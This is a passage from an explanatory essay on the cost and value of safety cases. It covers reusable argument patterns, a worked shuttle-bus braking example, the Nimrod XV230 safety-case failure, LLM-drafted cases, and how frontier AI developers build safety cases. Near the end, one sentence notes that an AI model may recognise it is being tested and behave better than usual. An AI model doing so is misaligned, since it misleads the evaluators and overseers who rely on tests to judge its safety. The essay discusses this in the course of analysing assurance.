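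| Why further reduction is disproportionate | A barrier along the pavement would cost 300,000 and remove little of the remaining risk |

The author didn't have to work out what kind of argument to make, and the last row reminded them to consider a barrier, which they might otherwise have forgotten. But somebody still had to test the brakes to get the 2.9 metres and get a quote for the barrier, because the pattern didn't supply either figure.

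### Moving the shuttle to a steep hill

Suppose the operator buys an identical bus for a route from the station to a hospital. The road goes down a 12% hill lined with parked vans, and a child could again step out 4 metres ahead of the bus. An engineer copies the filled-in argument, changes the name of the route and gets a new quote for the barrier. The bus, the software, the speed limit and the distance are all the same, so the argument looks as convincing as before.

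However, the brake tests took place on a level track. On a 12% slope, gravity pulls the bus downhill at about 9.81 × 0.119 = 1.17 m/s². If the brakes apply the same force as before, they now slow the bus by only 2.5 − 1.17 = 1.33 m/s². Assume that the bus holds its speed for the 0.5 seconds before the brakes take effect. From 10 km/h, or 2.78 metres per second, it needs

2.78 × 0.5 + 2.78² / (2 × 1.33) ≈ 4.3 metres

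to stop, so it hits the child.

The hidden assumption was that the road is level. It was implicit in the figure of 2.5 m/s², and nobody had any reason to mention it on the campus route. On the open road the mistake would have been harmless, because from 18 km/h the bus needs about 11.9 metres to stop on the hill instead of 7.5, still well short of the 20 metres at which it detects a child. An engineer who spot-checked the open-road claim would have found nothing wrong.

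The operator's claim that further reduction would be disproportionately expensive also fails. A lower speed limit costs almost nothing, and with a limit of 8 km/h the bus would stop in about 3 metres.

A better pattern for stopping would have a blank for {steepest gradient} and a warning not to reuse brake tests on steeper roads. *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011) lists traction, gradient, steering, and damage to the hardware or vehicle as factors that can affect how a driverless off-road vehicle stops. Somebody who had read that list would probably have asked about the hill. The next route might have a problem that isn't on the list, though, such as a dip in the road that hides people from the sensors.

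If the operator had copied the argument to nine routes, it would now have to find all nine copies. A company that records where it has used each pattern can find the copies in minutes.

### Reusing the case for a component

An author who uses a pattern still has to find all the evidence. A module comes with evidence, so it could save much more work. The maker of the shuttle's brake controller could write one safety argument for it, and every manufacturer that buys the controller could reuse that argument.

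The saving is largest when a product comes in many versions. Bate and Kelly, in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, point out that aircraft makers build computers from interchangeable modules to save money, then lose the benefit if each arrangement needs a safety case written from scratch. A shuttle bus manufacturer that offers three brake controllers, four sets of sensors and two door systems can build 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 different buses. It would need either 24 separate safety cases, or nine safety case modules, one for each component, plus 24 shorter arguments about how the components work together.

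Those shorter arguments can be hard to make because safety depends on how the parts interact. A bus's doors and brakes might each work perfectly, but opening the doors might briefly cut power to the brakes. Conmy and Bate, in *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*, attribute much of the expense of safety-critical systems to having to test both the components and the systems built from them.

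Regulators have been cautious for this reason. In *Compositional Certification* (2007), Rushby wrote that he knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed approving a system based on separately approved parts. Certifiers looked at the whole system and inside every component. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, with some weak provisions for reusing software components. Railways have gone further, with "generic product" and "generic application" safety cases, which ASCOS, a European aviation safety project, lists among its terms.

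The most detailed trial of modules comes from British military aviation. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) describes how a group of aerospace companies wrote a modular safety case for the software of an aircraft's mission computer. They wrote it alongside the conventional case so the aircraft project didn't depend on the experiment.

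For all but the most trivial changes, the companies had found that the cost of recertification depended on the size of the whole system, and often approached or exceeded the cost of the first certification. They wanted it to depend on the size of the change instead. Each module therefore lists what it guarantees and what it depends on. One module's guarantee meets another's dependency, which supports the second module's own guarantee, and so on along a chain. When something changes, engineers should need to recheck only the guarantees and dependencies it affects.

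The trial showed that the companies could write such a case for a full-scale system. The method for handling changes was still under development, so the trial didn't show that the case saved money. Fenn and colleagues simply assert that less rechecking will reduce the overall cost.

They are clearer about the extra costs. Before writing anything, the team has to predict how the system is likely to change and draw the boundaries between modules to contain those changes. It then has to find every dependency, which in the trial meant analysing the design by hand, and riskier systems would need a more formal method. Making a module general enough for other products adds further work. Fenn and colleagues give five things to consider before starting:

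1. whether the system is likely to change in ways the team can predict;
2. whether anyone will reuse the parts;
3. whether the design itself divides cleanly into parts;
4. whether the suppliers of bought-in components will cooperate;
5. whether the system is big and complex enough for the savings to matter.

If modules take an extra 600 hours to set up and save 60 hours per change, the company recovers the setup time after ten changes. A manufacturer with many customers and monthly software releases could make ten changes within a year, but an operator with one bus and a fixed route might never make that many.

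Modules can also hide assumptions, just as the copied argument did. In *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a module claiming that a computer keeps its applications separate. A note lower in the module limits the supporting evidence to two of the computer's partitions, p and q. Somebody who reads only the top claim could rely on it for an application running in a third partition. For the shuttle, the module might guarantee that hard braking begins within 0.5 seconds, while a note three levels down records that the tests used an empty bus.

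Fenn and colleagues therefore want the agreement that links two modules to list every limit that applies, including those lower down. They also found that letting other modules refer to more of a module's claims makes that module easier to reuse but makes the effects of a change harder to work out. So a module designed for reuse may be more expensive to maintain.

### When an old test still counts

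Engineers can sometimes reuse evidence even after a system changes. In *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse*, Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid give the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when its core gets too hot. The operator wants to raise the shutdown temperature by one degree so that the reactor can run hotter and make more money.

Somebody first has to check that the reactor itself is safe at the higher temperature. If the engineers rebuild the software and find that the new program is bit-for-bit identical to the old one apart from that one number, the old tests still count, because they exercised the same program.

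But suppose the number changes from 127 to 128. Because 128 is a power of two, the compiler might use a faster comparison and rearrange the program around it. The old tests may then miss some paths through the new program, so the engineers would need more. Both changes look the same to somebody reading the specification. Fenelon and colleagues recommend keeping such numbers separate from the rest of the program, which makes the first situation more likely.

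Even unchanged software can need new evidence if people use it somewhere else. If the shuttle detected every pedestrian during a year on a quiet campus, that doesn't show how often it would miss one outside a primary school.

To avoid repeating everything, Fenelon and colleagues suggest asking which claims a change affects directly and whether they are still true. If they are, the engineer writes down why and stops. If not, the company has to respond with a new design, a new operating procedure or more testing, and check that response in the same way. For the hill, the response might be the 8 km/h limit. The engineer would then have to ask whether such a slow bus creates a new hazard, perhaps because impatient drivers overtake it on a bend.

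### Who actually reuses arguments?

In *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns*, Odu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found 92 studies from 2003 to 2023 on assurance case patterns. SCSC publishes a catalogue of patterns that anyone can use. AgileSafe's argument templates are also patterns, each built around a particular standard.

There is much less evidence that companies use patterns. Habli and colleagues say that very little reuse of patterns has been reported, particularly between organisations, mainly because so few people publish their experiences. Companies may therefore reuse more than the literature suggests, but only six of the 17 companies that Stålhane and Myklebust interviewed mentioned reuse or patterns. According to *A Pattern-based Approach towards Modular Safety Analysis and Argumentation*, safety cases are widely reused in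 the car industry, but mostly in an ad hoc way that loses knowledge and traceability. This seems similar to the cutting and pasting that patterns were meant to replace.

Thirteen years after the aircraft trial, Fenn, Wei and colleagues (2020) reported in *Making Modular Assurance Cases Work Using Structured Assurance Case Metamodel(SACM)* that industry had also been slow to adopt modules.

The research also leaves out most of what a manager would want to know. Few studies compare the cost of safety case patterns that suit the same claim, or how much confidence each provides. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *I came, I saw, I certified*, complain that researchers sometimes test patterns on simple examples, such as part of a safety case for a simplified airbag controller. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, surveyed two decades of work and found little research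 on how patterns improve claims about safety.

Hawkins and colleagues tried their patterns on two real products and found that the main benefit was defining safety problems more precisely, rather than speed. For the driverless off-road vehicle, they had a requirement that it keep to its last good path if it lost its GPS signal. To use the pattern, they needed to state how the software could contribute to a collision, which the requirement didn't cover. They had to restate the problem as "software fails to plan a safe path when the signal is lost", which gave them something specific to look for evidence about.

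The other product was an aircraft system in which one piece of software checks the commands of another and blocks any that would be unsafe. Its developers planned to test each small part against its design, but these tests would prove little if the design was based on a misreading of the safety rules. Using the pattern, they found this gap early, when it was still fairly easy to fix. They also noticed that much of their effort went on general checks that didn't address any specific way the software could cause harm.

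This is encouraging, but Hawkins and colleagues were testing their own patterns, and they didn't record hours or compare their results with those of an engineer working without a pattern. They wrote only part of a safety case for the vehicle. An engineer who uses patterns this way may well spend more time on the case, because each gap they find creates work.

### Getting a program to write it

Programs could fill in patterns before modern language models existed. NASA (2015) describes a tool called AdvoCATE, which fills in the blanks with data that engineers have put in a suitable form. For the 30 tolerable hazards in the shuttle's log, such a tool could produce all 30 branches at once. Somebody still has to supply the data, and the tool can't check whether the data are right.

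Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, went further and generated some of the evidence automatically. One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that changes its speed and switches sensors on and off as conditions change. Whenever it needs a new setting, software checks mathematically that the setting meets the requirements and adds the result to the assurance case. If the software can't find a suitable setting within two seconds, the vehicle has to stop. This saves a lot of work, since no engineer could write a new case every few seconds. But both of their examples were proofs of concept, and the method assumes that the requirements and the underlying vehicle are correct. For example, a shuttle that used it could prove that it met a stopping requirement written for level roads, even if its route included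 a hill.

Language models can work from ordinary prose, so engineers don't have to put everything into tables first. This is appealing for large systems. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) mentions that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and that writing and maintaining a case by hand can take months.

In a 2025 project, DLR, the German Aerospace Center, used a language model to draft safety cases for U-SHIFT, its self-driving vehicle. People first divided the vehicle into smaller systems. The model then wrote separate safety cases for three of these systems, covering boarding, communication and control. The drafts corresponded well to the safety analysis and system descriptions the model had received. DLR cautions that its tests were limited and that larger projects could reveal inaccuracies and inconsistencies.

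Measuring how closely a draft matches its input is useful, because a draft that invents a test result is worse than no draft. But this doesn't measure whether the system is safe. If the safety analysis never mentions a hill, a faithful draft won't either. The DLR team also did some of the hardest thinking itself when it decided how to divide up the vehicle.

*LLMs as Judges* explores using language models as reviewers instead. A model that wrongly reported that evidence was missing would waste the time of whoever checked. Overlooking missing evidence would be more dangerous, because nobody would then go looking for it.

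Models can also suggest defeaters, which are reasons an argument might be wrong. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses an older kind of language model, trained on experts' judgements, to assess the suggestions. This could spare engineers from reading many poor ones, though its assessments can only be as good as those judgements. The paper points out that earlier studies generated parts of assurance cases without systematically assessing their quality. It also cites a 2025 comparison that found models' output "relatively good", but not good enough for certifying critical systems without human involvement.

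Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), are more sceptical. They had noticed growing enthusiasm for using language models in certification, and in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* they wanted to see "whether there was any science behind the buzz". A newsletter post about the report took its title from their conclusion, *Much remains to be demonstrated before LLMs can be considered fit*.

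Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so studies from that year are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 would get wrong. Current models can probably write a fluent and mostly accurate draft from good inputs. But it is hard to find a study that timed engineers with and without a model and then had assessors check both sets of safety cases for errors. Without one, nobody can say how much money the drafts save.

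### What cheaper drafting leaves to pay for

Writing is only part of the work. Suppose a safety case for the shuttle takes 500 hours, with 100 for writing, 250 for gathering evidence and 150 for review. If a language model reduces the writing to 20 hours, the total falls to 420, a saving of 16%. Even if the writing took no time, the company would save only 20% of the hours.

The model could also make the review longer. An assessor who questions a claim normally asks the person who wrote it, but if a model wrote it, perhaps nobody at the company can explain the reasoning. If the review takes 50% longer, it rises to 225 hours and the total to 495, which removes almost all of the saving. People may also be tempted to add even more unnecessary material to the safety case when writing it takes so little effort.

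Models could also reduce the work of gathering evidence, because they can find old test reports, write automated tests and set up simulations. In Kuramitsu's study of the student website, the missing evidence was a test with enough simulated users, which a model could easily write today. People still have to run physical tests, such as putting a dummy in front of the shuttle on a hill to see whether it stops.

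Language models may save the most time on the routine work for each release, such as checking that documents agree. A model could do much of this work, and an engineer could check the results quickly. In the earlier example with monthly releases, the manufacturer saved time overall only if this work took less than about 22 hours per release. Language models might make that realistic, even if they didn't help with the first draft.

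Using a model as the reviewer could cut costs further, but if a company uses the same model to write and review the case, both steps may overlook the same problems. It would also be hard to call that review independent.

### Would engineers still do the thinking?

Habli and colleagues suggest that writing safety cases by hand, which researchers often treat as a weakness, might be part of how they make systems safer. The work pushes engineers to understand their system better, as it did when the shuttle's engineer noticed the parked van. If so, automating it could lose part of the benefit.

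A model might also have noticed the van, and might have noticed the hill that the engineer missed. The company would then have found the problems at a lower cost, if somebody read the output and acted on it. But it wouldn't have an engineer who knows why the limit beside the vans is 10 km/h. That knowledge matters months later, when somebody at a daily meeting mentions an extra 0.1 seconds of delay and has to decide whether to worry about it.

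Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asks, "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?" One possible reason is that a rough report by somebody who knows the system can reveal what they are unsure about, while a polished one makes every claim sound equally certain. Bloomfield expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, will one day have to justify not using it.

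Researchers could test the effect on understanding fairly easily. They could ask some engineers to write the shuttle's safety argument themselves and others to correct a model's draft, then tell both groups that the shuttle is moving to a new route and give them a contour map of it. If the engineers who corrected a draft were much less likely to ask about the brakes, the time saved on writing would not seem to justify the loss of understanding.

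Until somebody does this, a cautious company could have its engineers write the main argument and then ask a model to look for flaws in it. Diemert and colleagues report from their interviews that this kind of search found about 25 problems at one company. A model could make the search cheap enough to repeat for every release. The company would save less on writing, because people would still do most of it.

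## What goes wrong when a case is written only to pass certification?

The companies that told Stålhane and Myklebust why they write safety cases all gave compliance as the reason. There is nothing wrong with wanting approval. The trouble starts with a compliance-only case, which a company writes to obtain approval without using it to find out whether the system is safe. The argument against such cases goes like this:

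1. A safety case makes a system safer by exposing weaknesses, which people then fix.
2. Somebody who writes a case only to get approval does better by keeping quiet about weaknesses.
3. So the company pays for the case and gets little or no safety in return.
4. Once the case has approval, people may trust the system more than they did before and stop looking for problems.

If all of this is true, a compliance-only case could be worse than no case at all.

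### Does approval reward silence?

Safety cases seem to make people fix things. In the North Sea, most of the money companies spent under the new regulations went on changes to the installations themselves. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, adds that the major accidents that used to recur there have stopped since safety cases came in. That is weak evidence by itself, because the Piper Alpha disaster had just given everyone in the industry good reason to be more careful anyway.

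Besides exposing weaknesses, a safety case records why the shuttle bus has to slow to 10 km/h beside the parked vans. Even a case written only for compliance could record this, if it was accurate and the driver had access to it.

Whether approval rewards silence depends on how likely the assessor is to find the problem. Suppose the shuttle's safety engineer notices the parked vans just before the assessor's decision. Reporting the problem would delay the launch by a month and cost 60,000. If the engineer says nothing and the assessor finds it, the delay is three months and costs 180,000. If the assessor finds it with probability q, silence costs q × 180,000 on average, which is less than 60,000 when q is below one third. This calculation leaves out the harm if the shuttle hit a child, and most engineers would report the vans without calculating anything. But a company that cares only about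 approval has a reason to report the problem only if the assessor is likely enough to find it.

Stålhane and Myklebust say that companies often use the safety case to absolve themselves of blame, in which case its author has the same function as the supplier's lawyer, who isn't expected to volunteer evidence against the client. An author can also disclose a weakness but bury it, by using the case as the "garbage can" that Stålhane and Myklebust complain about. A reader may never find the weakness among hundreds of pages on everything else.

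Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists similar problems in the safety cases it reviews. Some authors play down uncertainties, or defer problems to a plan for future work with no firm dates. When they rely on expert judgement, the experts usually support the claim and see no need to spend more money. ONR points out that honest experts would sometimes reject a claim. It doesn't say how many cases have these faults.

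### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft developed from the De Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. The fire destroyed the aircraft and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent investigation into the wider causes and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

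Haddon-Cave concluded that a duct carrying hot air had ignited fuel, which had most likely overflowed while XV230 was refuelling in the air. Engineers had created this danger by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding a branch for extra air conditioning in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. If he is right, quite possibly nothing on the aircraft broke. Most of the wreckage disappeared, and BAE Systems, the defence company responsible for much of the safety case, said at first that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. However, Haddon-Cave built on an earlier military inquiry, whose main findings British and American accident investigators had confirmed.

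New regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's case, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to figures from the Review quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

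When BAE Systems handed over its part of the safety case in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was both, so the safety case did contain the problem, marked as unfinished. But Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The Ministry's team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, then rated H73 as "tolerable".

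The case also contained serious factual errors. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator that Britain set up after the Review, describes several of them:

| Claim in the safety case | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area around the duct | The area had neither |
| Crews used the duct only to start the engines | They routinely used it throughout flights, for air conditioning |
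| Insulation kept the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and left some parts bare |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | In 1988, couplings leaked 30 times |

At one leak per million hours, the Nimrods would have had to fly 30 million hours in a year to have 30 leaks. That would take about 3,400 aircraft flying day and night. (If the estimate was for each coupling separately, it was less far out, but the Military Aviation Authority still calls it far too optimistic.)

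Anyone who flew in or maintained a Nimrod could probably have corrected the claim about engine starts. But the people who operated the aircraft at RAF Kinloss didn't know that the original safety case existed, and the only place to see all of it was a computer terminal at BAE Systems.

### Cuts and deadlines

Haddon-Cave blames pressure on money and time as well as individuals. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, he lists a 3% cut in the defence budget between 2000 and 2003 and assumed efficiency savings of 3% a year from 2000 to 2004. The part of the Ministry that supported in-service equipment also had to cut its output costs by 20% by 2005/06. The leaders of the Nimrod project team were preoccupied with these savings and with constant reorganisation, and gave the safety case much less attention than it needed. They also had to support the wars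 in Iraq and Afghanistan and keep 30-year-old aircraft flying longer than planned because the replacement was late.

A former senior RAF officer told the Nimrod Review that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead, whereas officers once had to be on top of airworthiness. In 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet warned that shrinking resources could threaten safety, but officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

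BAE Systems rushed its part of the Nimrod safety case and cut corners. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), it accepted full responsibility for failings in its work and apologised unreservedly.

More money might not have been enough. According to Haddon-Cave, most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. This complicates the claim that approval rewards silence. BAE Systems did conceal unfinished work, but many others seem to have expected no weaknesses and so didn't look for them.

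Nimrod supports the rest of the argument more strongly. Haddon-Cave thinks a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He was judging in hindsight, but there were warnings at the time, including the leaks and a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in November 2004. The Ministry therefore paid for a safety case without getting its main benefit.

He also found that the case gave representatives of the project team and QinetiQ a false sense of security. They already believed the aircraft was safe, so the case probably strengthened their confidence more than it created it. The imaginary fire suppression system was especially dangerous because, as the Military Aviation Authority points out, it could have discouraged people from thinking further about fires.

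In his accident report, Haddon-Cave criticised a "culture of paper safety" and blamed the way people prepared this safety case, but he wanted better safety cases rather than none. Critics sometimes overstate his criticism. For example, MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* states that the report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss.

### Leveson's objection

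In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. If a company asks an engineer to show that the shuttle is safe, the engineer will naturally look for evidence that it is, and may not notice evidence that it isn't. This can happen even to an engineer who is careful and completely honest.

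The assessor may develop the same bias. After reading 200 pages on why the shuttle is safe, an assessor needs some effort to think of a reason it might be unsafe that those pages don't mention. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

Some people doubt that safety cases are to blame. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, it doesn't also badly affect the engineers who check civil aircraft designs. A message in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same arguments about the same equipment both in civil aircraft certification and under safety-case rules, and that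 assessors seem to treat them the same way.

These replies are useful, because any company that wants approval has a reason to present its product favourably, whatever the rules. But the replies rest on personal impressions, and people are bad at spotting their own biases. The wording of the question probably matters too. "Did the bus stop within 7 metres in the specified test?" leaves less room for wishful thinking than "Is the bus acceptably safe?", although it may be the less important question.

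I mostly agree with Habli and colleagues, who reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that people only ever write them at the end of development, but take confirmation bias seriously.

### When the document takes over

Railway signalling has a different problem from the Nimrod's. In *Misuse of safety cases* (2019), Weits and Stanghellini, of the engineering firm Movares and the train manufacturer Alstom, say that the people who write signalling safety cases are usually closely involved in the project, but that delivering safety cases has come to replace managing safety.

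Weits and Stanghellini say that on many projects the safety case determines what safety work gets done and when, instead of summarising that work. Projects tend to drop work the case doesn't require and put off the rest until the deadline for the case. In the last few weeks, the safety team chases missing test reports, checks whether other people have updated documents without telling anyone, and rushes to close old issues. Some projects do only as much preparation as they think they need to pass.

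Approval then makes people reluctant to change the system, because any change invalidates the approved case unless the company can show that the change is insignificant. In practice, it is hard to tell which changes are. On one project, engineers had made a minor error in calculating the distances at which trains approach. Correcting it would have meant updating the approved documents, so the project instead told signallers to release a route by hand only if they knew that no train was approaching or that any approaching train had stopped. The restriction stayed in place for a long time, and safety depended on signallers remembering it.

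Security patches can get stuck in the same queue. Known bugs also pile up, and people find and record the same ones several times, which makes the system's state harder to judge. Customers become suspicious and ask for more updates to the safety case, each with a full assessment. The extra work gives the supplier another reason to avoid changes.

This suggests that a compliance-only case can delay improvements, besides costing money to write. But Weits and Stanghellini admit that they simplified and exaggerated, and call their paper "to some extent" a work of fiction. Their account of how projects go wrong is believable, but it doesn't show how many do.

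Their remedy is to keep hazard records, version records and test results up to date, so that anyone can extract a current safety case when they need one. The project should be doing much of this work anyway, but somebody has to do it from the first month instead of the last. The supplier and customer also have to agree early how they will manage safety, which can be awkward if the supplier wants to keep its processes confidential.

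### Is compliance worthless?

Following a standard has some value even when people do it without much thought. Stålhane and Myklebust point out that without standards, everyone would struggle to agree on what a product has to do. A standard at least sets minimum requirements, such as what the shuttle's sensors must achieve, and a case written only for compliance can show that the shuttle meets them.

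The Nimrod safety case failed even as a compliance exercise. QinetiQ's approval broke the relevant regulations and standards, and the Ministry's team didn't follow its own safety plan. If everyone had followed the rules, somebody would have read the reports and seen how many hazards were still open. But following the rules might not have helped with the parked vans, because no standard mentions them.

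Defenders of safety cases also say that critics are describing bad practice, which is true of most of the examples here. That defence is weaker if bad practice is common and the approval process encourages it. Kelly described many of the same faults in a 2008 article, before the Review, and ONR has found some of them in nuclear power. Eight years after the Review, Haddon-Cave (2017) was still warning engineers about compliance-only exercises in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

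A good assessor can reject a weak case, and HSE's hundreds of written notes to offshore companies show that regulators do raise objections. But the assessor has to read the case and know how to attack it, and Kelly warns that companies and regulators often overlook the skill of attacking a case. The Military Aviation Authority quotes a former railway inspector who found that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

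### Hawkins's method

Hawkins wants authors to start attacking their own arguments long before an assessor sees them. His method has six stages:

1. The author writes one level of the argument about risk, for example a top claim and the claims directly below it.
2. Before going any further, the author looks for serious reasons why any part of that level might be wrong.
3. The author decides how to answer each challenge. The options are to show that the challenge is mistaken, change the system or the argument, give reasons for confidence in a doubtful item, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or monitor the system in use.
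4. The author and the engineers carry out those decisions, then go back to the first stage for the next level down.
5. People who didn't write the case review it, ideally at several points during the project.
6. Once the system is in use, the company watches for new evidence and changes that might undermine the argument, and updates it.

A challenge can contradict a claim or undermine the reason for believing it. If the shuttle once failed to stop in time, that contradicts the claim that it always does. All the brake tests took place on level ground, which removes the reason for believing that the shuttle won't hit anyone on a hill, but doesn't show that it will.

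Hawkins also separates the argument about risk from arguments about staff qualifications, document quality and daily operation. This keeps the main argument short and makes it harder to fill the case with irrelevant material.

His example is an insulin pump whose hazard log lists blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. He raises five challenges at the first level alone. The last column below is an estimate of where the extra cost would fall, since Hawkins doesn't give any figures:

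| Challenge | Response | Likely extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pumps that the factory makes | Show that qualified people wrote and checked it | A document review |
| Users may modify the pump | Reject the challenge, because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof | Little, if the tests were due anyway |
| People may not use the pump as the guide describes | Train them and audit how they use it | Training and audits for as long as the pump is in use |
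| The hazard log may be incomplete | Show that the team looked for hazards properly, and let users report new ones | A review and a permanent reporting scheme |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions | Add the hazard to the log and a new claim to the argument | Evidence that the materials are safe |

The allergic reactions are the best example of why the method is useful, because an author who only had to address the three hazards in the log could have written a flawless argument without mentioning allergies.

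Challenging the claims also takes time. If the 500-hour safety case for the shuttle in the earlier example has 50 claims, and two engineers each spend half an hour challenging every one, that adds 50 hours, or 10%, before anybody acts on what they find. Hawkins expects the method to avoid some expensive late changes, which is plausible, but he hasn't yet tested it on a complex system or with independent authors. A company that cares only about approval could also turn it into another formality by raising only challenges it can easily answer.

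### The negative safety case

Stålhane and Myklebust suggest a simpler exercise, which is to write a second safety case that begins "The system is unsafe if…". No standard requires one, but they think it would help with future maintenance and with using the system in new places. For the shuttle, it might begin like this:

- The shuttle is unsafe if it needs more than 4 metres to stop beside the parked vans.
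- The shuttle is unsafe if its route is steeper than the track where engineers tested the brakes.
- The shuttle is unsafe if anyone changes the software so that hard braking starts later than 0.5 seconds after the bus detects an obstacle.

An engineer who wanted to move the shuttle to the hospital route could check this list in a few minutes and see the problem with the hill. A safety case in the usual form contains the same information only if its author thought to write down the assumption.

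It is easier to think of ways for a bus to be unsafe when that is the task, though the list will never be complete, and an author who didn't think of hills would leave them off this list too. If three people spent a day on it, the work would take about 24 hours, or 5% of the 500 hours, plus a little time to update the list after each change. Stålhane and Myklebust only suggest the exercise and report no trials, but it seems well worth trying for so little extra work.

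### Which savings are safe?

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be cheaper as well as better. He complained that many cost far more than the risks justified, and that their writers padded them to justify an invoice or give them a "thud factor". He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" and bringing the work in-house. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* explains that these would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

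Cutting the padding saves money for the author and the assessor, and makes a hazard like H73 easier to find. Weits and Stanghellini quote a railway engineer, Wim Coenraad, who thought that a project with good safety processes and records should need only "ten pages and two weeks" to explain them to its assessor. The project still has to do the safety work and keep the records.

Some savings remove the work that finds problems. The Nimrod's safety case would have cost slightly more if its writers had spent a few days with air and ground crews and QinetiQ had paid someone to read the reports. Outsourcing can be a false economy for the same reason. Haddon-Cave found that consultants often charged large sums to write safety cases for aircraft they knew little about and might never have seen.

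Spending less on minor hazards is sensible in principle, and Haddon-Cave recommended it, but it works only if the company knows which hazards are minor. The Nimrod project team had rated hazard H73 as tolerable, so if it had concentrated on the intolerable hazards, it would have passed over the one that probably destroyed the aircraft XV230.

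## How do frontier AI developers weigh the cost?

Unlike a shuttle bus that carries passengers along one road, a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) might write software for a bank, answer a patient's questions and help with research at the company that built it. Its developer has to decide how much of this a safety case should cover. Few developers have published anything like a complete safety case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most about its attempts, so much of the evidence comes from a single company.

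### Why is a general-purpose model harder to argue about?

Buhl and colleagues expect that a safety case for a frontier model will often have to cover many people using it in open-ended ways. Nobody can check all of those uses in advance. These safety cases usually cover only a few catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons, which saves a lot of work but leaves out more ordinary harms.

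Models also don't come with a specification of everything they can do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers design an aircraft control system to precise requirements, whereas AI developers train a model first and discover its abilities afterwards. A company that builds a product on someone else's model has a further problem, because the supplier may update the model without telling anyone.

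Testing gives weaker evidence of safety for AI models than for brakes. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every million conversations. A developer that tests it in 100,000 conversations has only about a 9.5% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of seeing the problem at least once. If the public has 50 million conversations with the model every day, the problem occurs about 50 times a day. By the rule of three, the developer would need 3 million test conversations without the problem to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

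Even 3 million tests might not be enough, because they show only how the model behaves in tests. Unlike a brake, a model may recognise that it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behave better than usual.

The easiest argument to make is that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever it tries to do. A developer can support this "inability argument" with the model's low scores on tests of dangerous skills. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, allows for a fairly simple argument of this kind at first. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer has to show that its safeguards work, that the model has no dangerous goals, or both, so the case takes more work as models improve.

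Finally, a developer that delays a release to finish its safety case may lose customers to one that doesn't write a case. The shuttle's operator has competitors too, but they need the same permission to run a bus. Most AI developers don't need any such permission, so the most careful company spends time and money on a safety case that its rivals can skip.

### Is it worth writing one?

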